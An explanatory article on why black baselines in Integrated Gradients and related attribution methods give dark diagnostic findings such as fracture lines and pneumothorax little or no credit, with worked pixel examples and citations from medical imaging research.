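# Zero-baseline failures in medical image attribution: when black pixels carry diagnostic meaning

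## What does an attribution map show, and why does it need a baseline?

An attribution map is an image that gives each pixel of an input picture a score for its contribution to a model's output. Researchers compute these maps for neural networks that classify X-rays, scans and tissue sections, usually to check whether a correct diagnosis is based on the right part of the image. Many methods compare the patient's image with a baseline, a reference image that should contain no information, and divide the difference in the model's output among the pixels. A plain black image is a long-standing choice of baseline. However, some diagnostic signs are black or nearly black, such as a fracture line or the air around a collapsed lung, and a black baseline can give those pixels no credit.

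### The gradient and saturation

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$, one per pixel. An image classifier is a function $F$ that turns this list into a score $F(x)$, such as the probability that an X-ray shows a fracture. Even a small image of 100 by 100 pixels has $n = 10{,}000$. The trained network's weights determine $F$ completely, but nobody can tell just by reading them which pixels mattered to a given patient's score.

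The gradient is the obvious tool for attributing a model's score to pixels. For each pixel, the partial derivative $\partial F/\partial x_i$ measures how fast the score would change if only that pixel became slightly brighter. In a linear model, the derivative is the pixel's coefficient, and the coefficient times the pixel value is the pixel's share of the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) therefore treats the product of gradient and pixel value as a reasonable starting point for deep networks. It is only a starting point because a deep network is not linear, and its gradient can be very different at two similar images.

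The best-known way this can fail is saturation. A network's score may climb steeply as the evidence for a class appears and then level off. Once it has leveled off, a small change to any pixel barely changes the score, so the gradient is close to zero, even for a feature the network depends on heavily. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one input variable: $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ its slope is zero, so the gradient attributes none of the score to $x$, even though $x$ is the only input.

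Large networks also saturate. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, as a photograph gradually fades in from the baseline. The output for the correct class rises sharply early on and then barely changes. Saturation is still a problem in medical work. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey from March 2026, lists it as a severe weakness of plain gradient maps.

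### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients (IG) as a remedy. Instead of measuring the slope only at the finished image, IG measures it all the way from the baseline to the image. Call the baseline $x'$. The blend $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is the baseline when $\alpha = 0$, the patient's image when $\alpha = 1$, and a mixture in between. If the baseline is black and the number 0 encodes black, the blends are simply the patient's image at reduced brightness. The score of pixel $i$ is

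$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The integral is the average of the pixel's gradient over all the blends. The term in front of it, the difference factor, is the difference between the pixel's values in the image and the baseline. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula the same way, into a "Delta" and the "Cumulated Gradients". A pixel can get a high score only if the output responds to it somewhere along the path and its value differs from the baseline's.

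The difference factor may look like an arbitrary weight, but it follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ grows, each pixel changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, so the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} .$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into the total change in output and the right side into the sum of all the IG scores:

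$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x') .$$

This property is called completeness. If a fracture classifier gives 0.92 on an X-ray and 0.02 on the baseline, the positive and negative pixel scores add up to 0.90. In the saturating example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 between input and baseline gives 1. This is the full change in the output, even though the gradient at the input is 0.

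Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to $x_1$ because the smaller value alone sets the minimum everywhere along the path. The Shapley-Shubik rule, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, gives each variable half. Both divisions satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". They argue for the straight path on grounds of symmetry, since IG is the only single-path method that always gives equal credit to two variables with interchangeable roles and equal values. An IG map therefore depends on a partly conventional choice of path as well as on the choice of baseline.

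In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced blends:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} .$$

In the saturating example, five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96, where the true value is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend using completeness to check the result by adding up the pixel scores, comparing the total with $F(x) - F(x')$, and taking more steps if the two differ. This check can detect approximation error but not an unsuitable baseline, because completeness holds for any baseline.

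### What the baseline stands for

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people credit or blame a cause by comparing the outcome with one in which the cause is absent. Saying that a drug caused a rash, for example, implies that there would have been no rash without the drug. A pixel's score needs the same comparison, and the baseline defines what it means for the pixel to be absent.

IG borrows its mathematics from a branch of game theory in which a player can be absent simply by not joining a coalition. A pixel can't be left out this way, because the network needs a number in every position, and any number may carry meaning. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates the problem with a model that takes a patient's blood sugar as an input. A zero meant as "no reading" would enter the model as a fatally low blood sugar level. Researchers use the word missingness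 for what it means for a feature to be absent from an input. Choosing a baseline amounts to choosing a definition of missingness, and every score in the map is relative to that choice.

### Why black seemed natural

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that most networks have a "natural" baseline, an input on which the prediction is neutral, and that for object recognition this is the black image. They recommended checking that the network's score on the baseline, $F(x')$, is near zero, and reported that black images meet this condition. When $F(x')$ is close to zero, the pixel scores add up to approximately $F(x)$, so a reader can interpret the map as dividing the output among the pixels without having to consider the baseline.

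They also saw that a baseline needs more than a low score. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and a map computed against that photograph might show traces of the microscope. So they also asked that the baseline convey "a complete absence of signal", which would make whatever appears in the map a property of the input alone. A black image contains no objects, is a valid input for the network, and looks empty to people. They acknowledge that an image of random noise has no objects either. Their argument for black over noise is about presentation, since black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

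These requirements are hard to apply to diagnosis. With 1,000 classes whose probabilities sum to one, a blank image can score near zero on nearly all of them. If a network has only two classes, "fracture" and "no fracture", and their probabilities sum to one, a black image must score at least 0.5 on one of them. A near-zero score for "fracture" is then a near-certain prediction of "no fracture" rather than a neutral output. The absence of signal is also hard to establish, because what black represents depends on the type of image. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) calls a near-neutral output "basic missingness" and considers it too weak a criterion for medical images, partly because the model has never encountered an all-zero image as a plausible medical input.

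In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues also applied IG to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They used a black baseline "like in the object recognition case" and gave no separate argument for using it on retinal images. In the map they published, the lesions' interiors received negative scores and the rims positive ones, which they took as a sign that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary.

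### Black baselines in recent medical papers

Nine years later, medical researchers still use black baselines, often without comment. In *Explainable AI-driven diagnosis model for early glaucoma detection*, Muduli, Sharma and colleagues (2026) apply IG and six other explanation methods to retinal photographs. Their baseline is "simply a black image with all values set to zeros". When describing the method, they don't explain why they chose black or report the model's score for the black image.

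Jiménez-Farfán, Constantine-Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies*, used MRI scans of 364 people with Parkinson's disease, whom their model sorts into four groups by the presence of apathy and impulse control disorders. They ran IG with a black volume as the baseline and 50 steps. They explain that they chose IG for its completeness, but not why the baseline should be black, and their methods section does not report the model's output for that baseline. The last step in preparing the scans was an edge filter, so a zero marks a place where the intensity does not change, whether the tissue there is dark or bright.

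Klein, Ziegler and colleagues (2026) studied pancreas sections from 100 donors with and without type 2 diabetes in *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*. They mention their black baseline in a parenthesis, again without giving a reason or reporting a check. They do admit that the choice of baseline can be ambiguous, which is partly why they also computed Expected Gradients (EG). EG averages IG over many baselines drawn from a set of images, usually the training data.

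*MvBody* (2025), which presents a model that predicts caesarean sections from 3D body scans and medical records, does give a reason for its baseline. It uses a black image for the scans and a row of zeros for the records because this "represents absence of signal", and it cites the 2017 paper. This is the same argument used for object recognition. Applied to the medical records, it has the blood-sugar problem unless zero is a neutral value for every entry. The method description does not mention testing the model's output on these baselines.

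Such a test takes a single run of the network and has been used in medical imaging before. Kapoor, Sleeman and colleagues (2022), in *3D deep convolution neural network for radiation pneumonitis prediction*, used CT scans and radiation doses to predict lung inflammation after radiotherapy. They chose a black baseline and verified that their trained model made no prediction on it. Their wording is a little unclear, since "no pneumonitis" was one of the model's three classes and they report no score.

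These papers show that the practice is current, but they are hand-picked, so they don't show how common it is. Habit and software probably both help sustain it. *Effective integration of multi-omics with prior knowledge to identify biomarkers*, from May 2025, describes an all-zero baseline as "customary" in image classification. Zeros are also the default in Captum, the software library Jiménez-Farfán and colleagues used to compute their maps. In a study of browning in apples, *Longitudinal CT Scanning for Explainable Early Detection of Postharvest Disorders*, Schut, Wood and colleagues (2026) distinguish this zero baseline from a black one, since an all-zero image is black only if zero encodes black.

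Other baselines are also used. *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification* (February 2025) compares each brain scan with the average scan of cognitively normal people. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a set of recommendations for models that analyse tissue slides, states that an inappropriate baseline can distort the scores and recommends that researchers report which one they used.

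On an X-ray, a fracture often appears as a dark line through bright bone, and a network that detects the fracture may well rely on that darkness. But the baseline, which is supposed to represent the absence of any finding, is also dark.

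## Why does a black baseline give dark pixels no credit?

The failure follows directly from the difference factor in the IG formula. If a pixel has the same value in the image and in the baseline, this factor is zero and so is the score:

$$x_i = x'_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = 0 \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = 0 .$$

With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero no matter how large its gradient is, even if the network responds more strongly to that pixel than to anything else in the image. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for a ResNet model trained on Imagenet dataset*, a tutorial for a software library that computes IG maps, warns that black areas "will always have zero attributions" with this baseline.

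### An example with three pixels

Suppose that three neighbouring pixels cross a bone, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. The outer two, $x_1$ and $x_3$, show bone. The middle one, $x_2$, lies where there may be a fracture. A very simple fracture detector is

$$F(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{x_1 + x_3}{2} - x_2\Big) .$$

Its output is how much darker the middle pixel is than the average of its neighbours, or 0 if it isn't darker. The output is 0 for intact bone, with values (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), and 0.8 for fractured bone, with values (0.8, 0, 0.8). These inputs differ only in the middle pixel, so its darkness accounts for the whole difference in output.

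With a black baseline of (0, 0, 0), the blend at $\alpha$ is $(0.8\alpha, 0, 0.8\alpha)$ and the output is $0.8\alpha$. At every blend after the baseline, the gradient is $(\tfrac12, -1, \tfrac12)$. The middle pixel's gradient is the largest in magnitude, and it is negative because brightening that pixel would lower the output. IG multiplies the gradients by the difference factors 0.8, 0 and 0.8, which gives scores of (0.4, 0, 0.4). The map highlights the bone on both sides of the fracture and leaves the fracture blank.

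Other baselines give very different maps for the same image and the same model:

| Baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Score of $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| White (1, 1, 1) | −0.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Intact bone (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

With a white baseline, the bone pixels get small negative scores because they are slightly darker than the baseline, and darker bone contrasts less with the fracture. If the baseline is intact bone instead, only the middle pixel differs from it, so that pixel gets all the credit.

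Every row sums to 0.8, so checking completeness cannot reveal the fault. The model outputs 0 on all three baselines, so the black one also passes the near-zero check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Using more steps wouldn't help, because the gradient is constant along the path and a single step gives the exact answer. Completeness even contributes to the misleading map, because the scores must add up to 0.8 and the middle pixel's score must be 0, which leaves the full 0.8 for the bone. Someone who saw only the map might conclude that the model detects bright bone.

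*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that a feature with a large score under one baseline can be less relevant, or even irrelevant, under another. The bone pixels are an example, since each gets half the credit under a black baseline and none under a baseline of intact bone.

### The middle pixel never changes along the path

The middle pixel's value is $0 + \alpha(0 - 0) = 0$ in every blend, so none of the blends shows how the output would change if bone filled the gap.

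This is a separate problem from the multiplication by zero, as a small change to the detector demonstrates. Let

$$G(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{x_1 + x_3}{2} - \max(x_2,\, 0.2)\Big) ,$$

which treats everything darker than 0.2 as equally dark. Its output is 0.6 on the fractured bone and 0 on the intact bone, so the middle pixel still decides the result. But with a black baseline, the middle pixel's gradient is now zero at every blend, since small changes near black have no effect on $G$. Both terms of its IG score are zero. With intact bone as the baseline, the pixel starts at 0.8 and darkens along the path. The output responds until the pixel reaches 0.2, three quarters of the way along, and the pixel gets the full 0.6.

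A different path between the same two images doesn't solve this. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a family of methods in which pixels can change from baseline to input at different rates, provided that each changes in only one direction. A pixel that is black in both images can't change under that rule, so it scores zero on every such path. Guided IG, a variant described in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), steers its path around regions where the gradient is small. This can reduce noise in a map, but because the baseline stays fixed, a black pixel gets no more credit.

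### The black ball and the killer whale

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues described the problem in *SmoothGrad* (2017), the same year that Sundararajan and colleagues published IG. They were discussing methods that multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, as IG does when the baseline is all zeros. If zero encodes black and a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, they wrote, the map "will never highlight the black ball".

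*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this in a photograph of a killer whale. The network correctly identifies the whale, but the IG map does not highlight the black parts of its body. In an interactive figure, readers can choose a different baseline colour and see that pixels of that colour lose their credit instead, even when they belong to the main object. The problem therefore occurs with any baseline colour, and black is only the most common case.

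The network may have relied on the whale's black skin, or it may have recognised the whale from its white patches alone. We can't tell which from the map, because the black skin would be blank in either case. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, trace this ambiguity to the fact that the baseline must itself be a possible input, so a real value can be the same as the one that stands for "missing".

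In diagnosis, the pixels that matter may systematically match the black baseline. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* calls this active suppression of the signal in the region of interest, because the difference factor "vanishes precisely where it should be largest". In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) rejected a black baseline for photographs of skin lesions because melanoma, a skin cancer, is often very dark. The difference between lesion and baseline would be close to zero, so the lesion would get almost no credit. They argued this from the formula and computed their maps with random-noise baselines instead.

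In colour images, the difference factor applies to each channel separately. A deep red pixel with no blue can get credit for its red value but not for its lack of blue.

### Nearly black pixels can count against the diagnosis

Real images contain noise, and a dark finding is rarely exactly zero. Suppose the middle pixel has a value of 0.1 instead of 0. The bone on either side is still much brighter, and the output falls slightly, to 0.7. With a black baseline, the scores are now (0.4, −0.1, 0.4), so the dark pixel that indicates the fracture counts as evidence against it.

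The arithmetic is correct. The middle pixel's value of 0.1 is brighter than black, and brightening that pixel lowers the output, so compared with a black pixel it makes a fracture look slightly less likely. Most readers of the map will instead have a comparison with intact bone in mind, and against that baseline the same pixel scores +0.7.

The next table repeats the calculation for several values of the middle pixel. With the black baseline, the two bone pixels score 0.4 each in every row.

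| Value of middle pixel | Model output | Its score, black baseline | Its score, intact-bone baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

The difference factor also limits the scores of pixels that are nearly black. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, if a fracture pixel has a value of 5 and a bone pixel has a value of 200, the fracture pixel would need an averaged gradient 40 times as large to get a score of the same size. So even when a dark finding has a score, that score will often be too faint to notice.

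The map's appearance depends on how the software turns signed scores into colours. Many maps show only absolute values, including those in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* and *Secure Diagnostics* (Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues, 2025), a study of fracture detection on X-rays. In the example, the −0.1 would become 0.1, and the fracture would show up as a faint highlight. But the highlight gets stronger as the pixel gets brighter. At 0.7, when the fracture has almost disappeared, the middle pixel would be highlighted more strongly than the bone on either side.

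Other maps show only positive scores, which removes the reversed sign but leaves the middle pixel blank in every row of the table, as if the model had ignored it. A map with separate colours for positive and negative scores keeps all the information, but a reader could easily conclude from it that the model misunderstands fractures. If the pixel is exactly black, it is blank in all three kinds of map.

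Plotting absolute values makes sense for plain gradients. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one, although both are equally good evidence of a ball. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs. With IG and a black baseline, however, taking absolute values hides the sign reversal.

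Sundararajan and colleagues published a retinal map with negative attributions inside the lesions and positive attributions at their rims. Sign reversal could also explain this pattern. They do not state whether the lesions were darker than the surrounding retina, but if the lesions were darker, a black baseline could produce the same pattern in a network that uses the whole lesion and not just its boundary.

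### Thin lines and wide dark regions

A black baseline is less misleading for a thin fracture line than the three-pixel example may suggest. A crack one pixel wide has bone directly on both sides. If the bone gets credit, the map shows two bright strips with a narrow gap between them. At normal viewing size, or after some smoothing, the gap disappears and the fracture appears to be highlighted. A doctor would look in the right place, although the credit belongs to the neighbouring bone.

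This depends on the model comparing the line with its surroundings, as $F$ does. A model that responded only to the darkness of the middle pixel, such as $1 - x_2$, would already give its maximum output on the black baseline. Its output on the image would be no higher, so the scores would sum to zero and the bone would get no credit either. Here the near-zero check would expose the problem.

The bright strips may also come partly from the image itself. Smilkov and colleagues note that multiplying by pixel values can copy a black-and-white edge from the image into the map, even if the gradients have no edge there. A sharp outline around a dark finding is therefore weak evidence that the network uses outlines.

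When the finding is a wide dark region, such as a large pocket of air, most of it disappears from the map. In a black square of 100 by 100 pixels, 396 pixels lie on the border and the other 9,604 have no bright neighbour. At best, the map shows an outline around an empty interior. The reader can't tell whether the network used the interior, and the outline is easy to miss among the other edges in a scan.

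An experiment by Ancona and colleagues shows that the interior of a dark region can matter to a network, and that IG can detect this with a suitable baseline. They trained networks on handwritten digits in which −1 encoded the black background and 1 the white strokes, so their baseline of zeros was mid-grey. For one network, IG gave high scores to the dark hole in the middle of a 0, where the absence of a stroke is a reasonable clue to the digit. When they replaced the highest-scoring pixels with grey, one after another, the output changed considerably. With a black baseline, the pixels in the hole would have scored zero. The example covers only a single digit and a small network.

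### Which other methods share the problem?

Switching to another attribution method often doesn't fix the problem. Ancona and colleagues rewrote several popular methods in a common notation and found that they all multiply some form of gradient by the pixel's value or by its difference from a baseline. The table groups the main methods by what they compare a pixel with, and lists each method's score for the middle pixel of the fractured bone (0.8, 0, 0.8).

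| Method | What it compares the pixel with | Score of the black middle pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Zero, implicitly | 0 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (basic rule) | Zero, implicitly | 0 |
| IG, DeepLIFT or KernelSHAP with a black baseline | The chosen baseline | 0 |
| Occlusion with a black patch, one pixel wide | The patch | 0 |
| Occlusion with a mid-grey patch, one pixel wide | The patch | 0.5 |
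| GradientSHAP | Many images from the data | Depends on those images |
| Plain gradient | Nothing | −1 |
| Grad-CAM | Nothing | No score for single pixels |

Gradient times input has no baseline setting, so it is easy to overlook that it gives black pixels no credit. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that it implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer. Ancona and colleagues proved that its basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. Neither method lets users choose a better baseline.

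Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT method lets the user choose the baseline. It runs the network on the image and on the baseline, compares each unit's activity in the two runs, and passes the differences back to the pixels. For handwritten digits, they used a baseline of all zeros because the background is black. Najafi and colleagues used the same baseline for fracture X-rays. They expected an ideal map to give high positive scores to the pixels along the fracture line. If zero encodes black in their images, the pixels of a fully black crack equal the baseline, so the formula cannot give them high scores.

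SHAP is a family of methods based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that adds features one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each feature the average change in output from adding it. Sarpong and Commey include among SHAP's defining axioms that a feature equal to its baseline value must score zero. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running the model on many partly masked inputs, compares the image with a fixed baseline by default. If that baseline is black, adding a black pixel never changes the output, so it scores zero. A nearly black pixel's score also has its sign reversed. With the middle pixel at 0.1, its exact Shapley value is about −0.07.

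DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT and has the same weakness when its baseline is black. Like EG, GradientSHAP averages IG over many baselines from the data, so a black pixel loses credit only against baselines that are also black there. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "often pathological" for images. In their view, using it conflates a pixel's importance to the model with having a nonzero value.

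Occlusion covers part of the image with a patch and measures how far the output falls. A black patch over a black pixel changes nothing, but one that covers all three pixels of the example also removes the bone, and the output drops from 0.8 to 0. Black patches can therefore locate a thin fracture roughly, but they have no effect when they fall entirely inside a wide black region. Ancona and colleagues found that only their larger patches picked out the main subject of a photograph. Margeloiu and colleagues used patches of 50 by 50 pixels, far wider than most fracture lines. A grey patch does change black findings, but it has no effect on findings of the same grey.

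Plain gradients use neither a baseline nor a difference factor. Neither does SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, unless someone multiplies the result by the image afterwards. Grad-CAM works on one of the network's inner layers. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by its average gradient for the diagnosis, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero. A feature map can be active over a dark gap, so dark findings can get credit, but the result is coarse. In the network that Margeloiu and colleagues used, it was a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels of the image.

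One comparison on fracture X-rays is consistent with this analysis. Najafi and colleagues asked orthopaedic surgeons to mark the fractures on 69 images and counted how many of the marked points fell within the top 15% of each attribution map. Plain gradients covered the most points for all six models, and for the standard model they covered 26%, compared with 11% for IG. The difference factor may explain part of the gap, but the study wasn't designed to test it. IG ran with either a zero baseline or a mean-based one, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

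### What happens without the difference factor?

Plotting only the averaged gradients, without multiplying by the difference, makes the fracture pixel stand out. For the fractured bone, this gives $(\tfrac12, -1, \tfrac12)$. But these values measure how much the output would change per unit of brightness, not how much each pixel contributed to this patient's result.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two investments. Suppose each dollar in the first grows to \$1.05 and each dollar in the second grows to \$10. An investor who puts \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second ends up with \$115,000. The second has the higher rate, which helps in deciding where to put the next dollar, but \$105,000 of the final sum came from the first. Gradients are like the rates, and they must be multiplied by the amounts to get the contributions.

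The averaged gradients of the fractured bone sum to 0 while the output is 0.8, so completeness fails and can no longer be used to check the calculation. The map also no longer reflects how dark the fracture is, so a barely visible fracture and an obvious one would produce identical maps. Raising the middle pixel to 0.7 lowers the output to 0.1, but the averaged gradients are still $(\tfrac12, -1, \tfrac12)$.

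The difference factor is also useful for the air outside a patient's body, which is black in almost every X-ray. A network can have sizeable gradients there even though those pixels never vary, and a black baseline gives them a score of zero, which is what most users would want. But it also gives a black fracture a score of zero.

Even without the difference factor, the map depends on the baseline, because the method averages gradients over the blends, and the fracture pixel is black in all of them. The modified detector $G$ doesn't distinguish between shades darker than 0.2, so the pixel's averaged gradient is zero, as is its plain gradient at the patient's image. To detect this pixel's influence, a method has to run the network on at least one image in which the pixel is brighter than 0.2.

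## Which diagnostic signs are dark, and when does a zero baseline mean black?

Whether a real attribution map loses its most important pixels depends on how the disease looks and how the software codes brightness. Some findings are dark and others are bright, and the same finding can be dark in one type of image and bright in another. A zero baseline is black only if zero encodes black. Several common preprocessing steps make zero encode grey or even white, and pixels of that shade lose credit instead.

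### Dark findings on X-rays

An X-ray image records how much of a beam passes through the body. Bone stops much of the beam, and air stops hardly any. Bone is therefore darker than its surroundings on the raw sensor, as *Bone-tissue decomposition of a single X-ray image via solving a Laplace equation* explains. Modern systems often reverse this with a subtraction step that makes bone bright, so black on the finished image marks where the most radiation reached the detector. This is hard to reconcile with the reason Sundararajan and colleagues gave for black baselines, that black conveys "a complete absence of signal".

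Radiologists call dark areas lucent or radiolucent, and bright ones dense or sclerotic. *Comparing the Healing Abilities of Fluorapatite and Hydroxyapatite Ceramics*, a study of bone-repair materials, gives the general rule that a loss of bone density shows up as radiolucency and a gain as radio-opacity. Tumours and infections that eat into bone usually look dark because they leave less bone in the path of the beam.

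Fracture lines are dark because they are gaps. One type of stress fracture at the front of the shin bone is named for this. In *The Dreaded Black Line*, Al-Janabi, Gupta and Döring (2023) describe a 19-year-old athlete whose X-ray and CT scans showed several lucent (dark) lines across the outer layer of the bone. Such a line can be the only visible sign at first, and they warn that doctors can easily overlook it. In *Glossary of terms for musculoskeletal radiology*, Palmer, Bancroft and colleagues (2020) describe a similar dark line across the thigh bone in patients who have taken bone-preserving drugs for years. In the knee, a lucent line just under the joint surface, called the crescent sign, is specific to osteonecrosis (bone death), according to *Subchondral insufficiency fractures, subchondral insufficiency fractures with osteonecrosis*.

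Not every fracture appears as a dark line, however. When an injury drives two fragments into each other, the overlap can appear as an area of abnormal density, as MSD Manuals' *Common Types of Fracture Lines* notes. *Imaging of musculoskeletal injury* also lists sclerotic lines among the signs of an acute fracture. According to Al-Janabi and colleagues, doctors usually recognise a stress fracture by the bright new bone around it, and find the dark line only on closer inspection. A black baseline could produce a convincing map of such a fracture, because the bright new bone would get credit. The dark line would get little or none, so nobody could tell from the map whether the network had used it.

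The reverse mistake, a false alarm, would be just as hard to see. Blood vessels enter bone through small channels, which Radiology Masterclass' *There are many normal features which can mimic fractures* describes as black lines that doctors often confuse with fractures. If a network made the same mistake, a black baseline would hide the cause, because a fully black channel would always get an attribution score of zero.

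In a pneumothorax, air escapes into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly collapses. The main sign on an X-ray, according to the review *Spontaneous Pneumothorax*, is a visible line at the edge of the lung, separated from the chest wall by "a lucent space without lung markings". Healthy lung is also mostly air and looks dark, but fine grey vessels run through it. The evidence is therefore a thin bright line and a dark area without vessels. With a black baseline, an attribution method can assign credit to the line but hardly any to the dark area. When the patient lies on their back, the line may not be visible, and an unusually deep, dark angle at the base of the lung may be the only clue.

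A single chest X-ray network usually detects both dark and bright findings. *TorchXRayVision* (2021), which presents a library of chest X-ray datasets and models, lists 38,513 positive labels for pneumothorax, 15,499 for fracture and 156,156 for effusion, which is fluid around the lung that appears white. A developer who tests a black baseline on effusions could get sensible maps and then use the same baseline for pneumothorax, where it hides much of the evidence.

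### Dark findings in other images

Each imaging method has its own reason for making a pixel dark. The table lists typical appearances, to which there are many exceptions.

| Type of image | What makes a pixel dark | Dark findings | Bright findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | Little material in the beam | Fracture lines, destroyed bone, pneumothorax | Fluid around the lung, calcifications |
| CT of the head | Low density | Early stroke, air inside the skull | Fresh bleeding, calcifications, tumours that take up contrast agent |
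| Susceptibility-weighted MRI | Iron or calcium disturbs the magnetic field | Microbleeds, calcifications | Few |
| T1-weighted MRI with contrast agent | Weak signal, as from fluid | Cysts, dead tumour centres | Tumours that take up the agent |
| Ultrasound | Few echoes | Fluid-filled cysts | Stones, calcifications |
| Stained tissue slide | Dye absorbs light | Crowded cell nuclei | Holes and gaps in the tissue |
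| Skin photograph | Pigment absorbs light | Many melanomas | Scar-like pale areas |

A stroke cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain, and the affected tissue takes up water. Water is less dense than brain, so the area darkens on CT, but in the first hours the change is slight and the tissue is still grey. Microbleeds, which are tiny old haemorrhages, can appear black on MRI because they leave behind iron that disturbs the surrounding magnetic field and removes the signal over an area larger than the deposit itself. A cyst is black on ultrasound because clear fluid reflects almost no sound. Its wall and the tissue behind it are bright, so a black-baseline map may highlight them even if the network relied on the fluid.

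The same abnormality can look dark with one imaging method and bright with another. The shin fracture that Al-Janabi and colleagues describe was a black line on X-ray and a bright one on MRI. Bone islands, which are harmless lumps of compact bone, change from bright to dark. Palmer and colleagues describe them as dense on X-ray and CT but as "signal voids" on every type of MRI scan. Brightness can also change as an injury heals. *Ultrasound imaging of bone fractures* reports that the soft callus around a healing fracture looks dark on ultrasound at first because it lets sound through, then looks bright once it turns into bone, which reflects sound. A baseline may therefore suit a diagnosis with one imaging method or at one stage of healing but not another.

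Tissue slides differ from the other images in the table because their empty background is white. Pathologists stain a thin slice of tissue and shine light through it, so bare glass is the brightest part of the picture, and white is the closest colour to "nothing here". With a black baseline, bare glass has the largest difference factors and the darkest nuclei have the smallest.

Doctors use those dark, densely packed nuclei for diagnosis, according to *Transfer Learning from One Cancer to Another via Deep Learning Domain Adaptation* (2026). In that study, Cheung, Savine and colleagues trained networks to recognise cancer in tissue from different organs. For their IG baseline, they set each colour channel to its average over the training images instead of using black or white, so the nuclei are darker than the baseline. They ran IG with 100 steps. In their map of a breast cancer slide, the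 nuclei have strongly positive scores. This fits the arithmetic, but it's only one image, and they did not compare it with a black-baseline map.

A finding can also match a zero baseline without looking black. In oesophageal manometry, a thin catheter measures pressure at many points along the gullet while the patient swallows, and software plots the readings as an image with time on one axis and position on the other. A normal swallow produces a wave of contraction, called peristalsis, which appears as a band of high pressure moving down the gullet. In some disorders this wave is missing. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* gives this as an example of a disease that consists of an absence, since low values encode the missing contraction. The usual display shows low pressure in blue, but IG works on the numerical values, so a zero baseline matches low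 pressure whatever its colour. The paper names pneumothorax as a related case because the lung boundary or contrast can be missing.

### Melanoma and the black baseline

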